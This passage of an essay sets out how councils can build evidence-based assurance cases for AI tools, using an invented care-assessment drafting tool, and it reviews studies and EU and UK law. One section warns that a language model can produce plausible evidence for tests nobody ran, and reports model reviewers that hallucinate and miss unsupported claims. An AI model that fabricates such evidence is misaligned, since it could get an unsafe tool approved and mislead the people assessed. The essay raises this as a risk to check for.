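Burr and Leslie extended the method from safety to goals such as fairness and explainability. Their main example is an imaginary hospital tool that sorts incoming patients by how likely they are to deteriorate. The claim "this tool is fair" is too vague to support, so the team has to name the tool, the staff who will use it, the setting and the kind of fairness they mean. They then list what has to be true of the tool and of the project, and collect evidence for each item. For instance, they might ask clinicians and social care workers whether the data underrepresents people who struggle to get medical care.

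Some of their evidence shows only that the team did something. In one example, an early impact assessment is used to support the claim that the project has met its sustainability goal at the design stage. That may be the best evidence available before anyone has built the tool. But an impact assessment shows that people thought about possible harms, not that they predicted them correctly, so it is weak support for a tool already in use.

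The *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, free software from the Alan Turing Institute and University of York, helps teams build an assurance case as a diagram and share it. The institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* describes its use for products such as wellness apps and decision support for clinicians. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* includes two case studies on fairness and health equity. LOTI's *More than a checklist exercise* introduced the software to London's local government. The software can show a council which claims have no evidence attached, but someone still has to judge the quality of the evidence that is there.

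Porter and colleagues provide a ready-made structure for an assurance case. Its top claim is that using the system will be ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The team deploying the system supports this claim by working out who benefits, who bears the remaining risks and whose freedom to run their own life the system restricts, then arguing that this distribution is fair. Transparency supports every step, because nobody can assess the argument without information about the system and the decisions behind it.

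The most useful question for a council is who benefits from the tool and who bears the risk. If an AI tool saves an assessor an hour, she and the council benefit, while Mrs Hale, the person being assessed, bears the risk of a wrong assessment. This is easier to defend if the assessor spends part of that hour with Mrs Hale, and harder if the council uses it to give the assessor more cases. An average error rate would not reveal this difference.

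"Reasonably reject" is harder to apply. Porter and colleagues don't require everyone to agree, since someone can object to anything. But a council that decides for itself which objections are reasonable can dismiss the inconvenient ones. Porter and colleagues want affected people to help write and check each assurance case, which reduces this problem. Their example, a robo-taxi service in a city centre, is imaginary, and they don't say how a team would carry out the analysis at each stage.

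### An assurance case for care needs assessments

In this invented example, a council wants its older people's team to draft care needs assessments with an AI tool. Its top claim is:

> When social workers in the older people's team use version 4 of the tool for first assessments of people living at home, the assessments they sign are at least as well grounded as those they write without it.

The claim is about signed assessments because those are what affect Mrs Hale. It doesn't cover hospital discharges, reviews of existing care or version 5. Four sub-claims support it, one for each kind of statement in an assessment.

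| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious factual errors and omissions are no more common than without the tool | Staff compare signed assessments of both kinds with recordings of the visits | Staff used the tool's transcripts instead of the recordings |
| The rules cited are current and apply to the person | Someone who knows the policies opens every one cited | The council has replaced its falls policy since the check |
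| The decisive facts get the right weight | Experienced assessors list those facts from the record, then grade the assessments without knowing how colleagues wrote them | The graders read the assessments before making their lists |
| Recommendations follow from the facts and don't change with irrelevant details | Results from closed cases and swap tests | The supplier has changed the model since the tests |

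The council should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results. Suppose it will accept the tool only if it adds at most three assessments with a serious factual error per 100. Staff check 100 assessments of each kind and find serious errors in six written with the tool and eight written without it. With samples this small, the tool could still be adding about five per 100, which is over the limit. If the error rates stayed the same, the council would need to check about 200 of each kind to rule out an increase of more than three per 100.

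The assurance case also needs to explain why the error rate is low. If the drafts are good, a busy month for reviewers may do little harm, but if careful reviewers are correcting bad drafts, many errors could get through. Planting errors in drafts can show how much the low error rate depends on the reviewers.

The council can sometimes resolve a doubt without abandoning the tool. If only the falls policy has changed, someone can spend an afternoon rechecking the assessments that cite it. If staff checked facts against transcripts, they can go back to the recordings, provided the council has kept them. If the supplier has changed the model, the fourth sub-claim has no evidence until the council repeats the tests. In the meantime, staff could leave the recommendation blank in the draft and write it themselves.

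The council can start the assurance case before it buys anything. Burr and Leslie describe building one in stages, from an outline to test results and then to evidence from live use. At the outline stage, the council would write the four sub-claims, set the limits and ask suppliers which evidence they already have. If a supplier won't give notice of model changes, the council can then deal with that in the contract. Once the tool is in use, someone should return to the relevant row of the table after any policy change, new version or cluster of complaints.

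### How a weak version passes

Here is another assurance case for the same tool:

> Drafts are accurate because a qualified social worker checks every one. They reflect current rules because the tool searches the council's policy library. Staff consider each person's circumstances, as the council's practice guidance requires. Recommendations remain a professional decision, and all 140 staff have completed AI training.

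This case contains no information about any individual assessment, even though every sentence in it could be true and the council could attach a document to each. A director with twenty minutes to read it would probably still approve it, because it covers all four sub-claims and sounds responsible.

A reader can test each piece of evidence by asking whether it would look different if the claim were false. The training register would list the same 140 names whether those staff caught most of the errors in the drafts or hardly any. The practice guidance would be the same even if every draft left out the hour Mrs Hale spent on the floor. A comparison of 200 signed assessments with the recordings would show more errors if the claim were false.

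Policies and training belong in an assurance case alongside the test result, but they can't replace it. They can give reason to expect a good result to last, for instance because new staff will learn the same checks as those who took part in the test. They can also show who is responsible for stopping use of the tool.

A common variation cites a figure from the supplier, such as "98% accurate". This is at least a result, but the council has to find out what the supplier counted. If the figure is the share of words transcribed correctly, a tool can score 98% and still turn "go in" into "go on", reporting a suicide risk that doesn't exist.

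### Assurance cases written or reviewed by AI

A council that drafts assessments with AI will be tempted to draft the assurance case with it too. A language model can easily produce four sub-claims with plausible evidence under each, even if nobody has run the tests.

In *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2025) had language models including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 write assurance cases about data protection. The models worked from requirements in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), not from an organisation's records. Different models always produced the same number of main claims for a requirement, while the number of sub-claims differed by 0.24 on average and the number of evidence items by 2.9. The counts therefore varied least for the claims, which follow from the rules, and most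 for the evidence, which an organisation has to supply. Ikhwantri and Marijan point out that such measures can't establish whether a case is factually or legally correct.

In another test, smaller language models judged whether a contract clause satisfied a particular GDPR requirement. On 1,511 pairs of requirements and clauses from real agreements, the best model scored 0.88 on a measure that combines missed matches and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The best earlier method scored 0.85, and some of the other models scored 0.5 or lower.

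The models performed worse as the number of steps between a claim and its evidence grew, unless they also received the steps in between. This experiment used only the AI-written assurance cases, so it can't show how the models would handle a real one. But the lesson is sensible for human readers too, so a council should write out every step between "staff checked 200 assessments" and "the tool is acceptable".

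Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers of four published assurance cases written by people, from the automotive, medical and computing fields. Each model reviewed each case against four criteria, with three kinds of prompt and five runs of each, which produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

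Clear instructions helped a lot. DeepSeek-R1 did best overall, averaging 1.95 (lower is better) when its prompt contained step-by-step instructions and an example of a good review. But the models were better at sounding informative than at being useful. When they looked for doubts that could defeat an argument, their reviews under the two more detailed prompts averaged 1.1 to 1.7 for informativeness and 2.7 to 3.55 for usefulness.

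Some of the individual findings were good. In the safety case for a pump that gives patients pain relief, DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that nothing supported the claim that the designers had dealt with the risk of an overdose. In the same document, Gemini wrongly reported that another claim lacked evidence, apparently because two claims shared a label. All four models sometimes hallucinated and missed some unsupported claims. They also reported supporting documents as missing when the documents existed but nobody had provided them to the models.

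The models also scored the assurance cases, and their scores agreed with one another about as often as would be expected by chance. A council will therefore learn little from asking a model to mark an assurance case out of five.

These results come from four models dating from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may do much better. The study also had no agreed list of the flaws in each document, so the share that the models found is unknown. A council could test its own reviewer, human or AI, by removing the evidence for a few claims in a document and checking whether the reviewer notices.

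Until it has done so, the safest job for AI is to suggest doubts. Someone can dismiss a bad suggestion in a few minutes, and a good one, such as that the graders saw the drafts too early, gives the council a chance to repeat the grading. Invented evidence is much more dangerous, because it can get a bad tool approved. Staff should therefore enter the evidence themselves, with a link to the results and the name of whoever ran the test. An AI reviewer's approval should not count as evidence, since AI graders can share a weakness with the tool they are grading.

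### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes many systems used in education, public services and justice as high-risk, including those that evaluate what pupils have learned, those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, and those that help judges apply the law to the facts. A system that only does preparatory work can be exempt, but not if it profiles people. Profiling can include automatically evaluating someone's health, so a supplier would find it hard to claim the exemption for a tool that recommends how much care Mrs Hale needs.

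Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems in education, public services and justice.

The Act doesn't bind an English council using a tool on its own residents. But a supplier that also sells the tool in the EU will need test results, and the council can ask to see them. The table compares the main EU duties with two British ones.

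| Duty | Who and when | What meets it | Evidence about outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: testing and accuracy | Suppliers, from December 2027 | Tests against measures set in advance; published accuracy levels | Yes, for the product |
| EU: human oversight | Suppliers and users, from December 2027 | A design that people can understand and override; competent staff with the authority to do so | No set catch rate |
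| EU: fundamental rights impact assessment | Mainly public bodies and providers of public services, from December 2027 | A document, before first use, on who could be harmed, how, and what the organisation will do | No |
| EU: AI literacy | Suppliers and users, now | Measures to support staff's knowledge | No |
| UK: public sector equality duty | Public authorities, now | Proper consideration of equality, including whether software is biased | Partly |
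| UK: algorithmic transparency record | Central government; voluntary for councils | A published description of the tool | No |

Only the first EU duty clearly requires test results, and a supplier's tests can't show how well a particular council's staff use the product. The oversight rules rightly address automation bias by requiring that reviewers can stay aware of it. But an organisation could appoint trained reviewers with full authority to reject drafts and never find out how many errors they catch.

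The 2026 changes make some of the documents easier to produce. A public body may now fill parts of its fundamental rights impact assessment with references to its data protection impact assessment, and the EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire for the fundamental rights assessment, which may be an automated tool. Cross-referencing is reasonable where the two assessments would repeat the same facts. But organisations write both before they have results, so neither need contain any evidence from real AI-written assessments.

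Under the weakened literacy duty, organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Another change allows organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias, subject to strict safeguards. However, the regulation states that this permission does not oblige organisations that use AI tools to look for bias. The change removes one obstacle to testing, but a council can still choose not to test.

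British equality law is stricter on this point. Under the Equality Act 2010, public authorities must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a police force had breached this duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased, but it rejected the manufacturer's commercial secrecy as an excuse for failing to check.

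The same reasoning probably applies to a council's drafting tool, especially now that the LSE study has shown that one model described women's needs in less serious terms than men's. The duty doesn't require equal results, and the ruling sets no particular test. But running a swap test lets a council show what it did to check for bias, which it can't do with only a written statement that "the tool will be used fairly".

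A record published under a transparency duty lets Mrs Hale's daughter find out that the tool exists and what the council uses it for, which she needs to know before she can ask about it. The record can be complete and accurate even if the drafts are poor. The EU's separate rule on marking AI-generated content, which has covered older systems as well as new ones since 2 December 2026, has the same limit, because marking text as AI-generated doesn't show whether anything supports it.

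### Cost, false comfort and self-assessment

Checking 400 assessments at an hour each takes 400 hours. Averaged over all the assessments a council completes in a year, that is easy to justify for a council that completes 10,000, at under two and a half minutes each, but for one that completes 800 it is half an hour each, which could use up most of the time the tool saves.

Burr and Leslie answer the objection about cost by saying that the effort put into an assurance case should be proportionate to the risk. A tool that only corrects spelling needs a short note and a few checks. Small councils that use the same tool could also share the tests of its drafts and split the cost. Each council would still have to test its own reviewers, because a team with twice the caseload may catch far fewer errors. A council that can't afford even its share of the testing can still use AI for tasks where mistakes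 are easy to see.

The more serious objection is that an assurance case can give false comfort. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, was lost over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The defence company BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft. Burr and Leslie quote an independent review, which found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers", and that writing it had become a paperwork exercise. It gave people who might otherwise have worried about the aircraft a reason to believe it was safe.

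Burr and Leslie blame the organisation's culture and argue that it would be premature to give up on the method. That answer is incomplete, because a method that works only in careful organisations may add little to the care they already take. They also acknowledge that there is no conclusive evidence that safety cases make systems safer. This is partly because disasters are too rare for useful comparisons and industries prepare safety cases in very different ways.

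The first reason doesn't apply to care assessments. A large council may produce several faulty assessments every week, so it could find out whether assurance cases help. It could introduce them for half of its teams, chosen at random, and compare the errors in signed assessments after six months. If there is no difference, the council should spend the time on something else.

The remaining objection is that the council would be assessing its own work. In safety-critical industries, the company that builds a system reviews its own assurance case, and then a certification authority decides whether to accept it. A council usually has no equivalent authority to decide on its case. Data in Government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025) introduced an ethics framework for the British public sector with a self-assessment tool. The tool can help a team notice what it has overlooked, but the team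 answering the questions also wants the project to go ahead.

Burr and Leslie want assurance cases to be open to challenge, and cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that trust depends on being able to "actively check one another's claims". Publishing an assurance case helps, but few relatives have time to read it, and the underlying records are confidential.

Two councils could solve much of this by reviewing each other's assurance cases. Each would give the other's staff secure access to the evidence, under a data-sharing agreement, and ask them to defeat at least one sub-claim. Local carers and older people could decide beforehand which errors count as serious, since a manager might overlook one that matters a lot to them. Each council should also plant a flaw in its own case, such as a swap test from an earlier version of the tool, and tell the other about it after the review.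 If the reviewers approve the case without noticing the old version number, someone else needs to review it.
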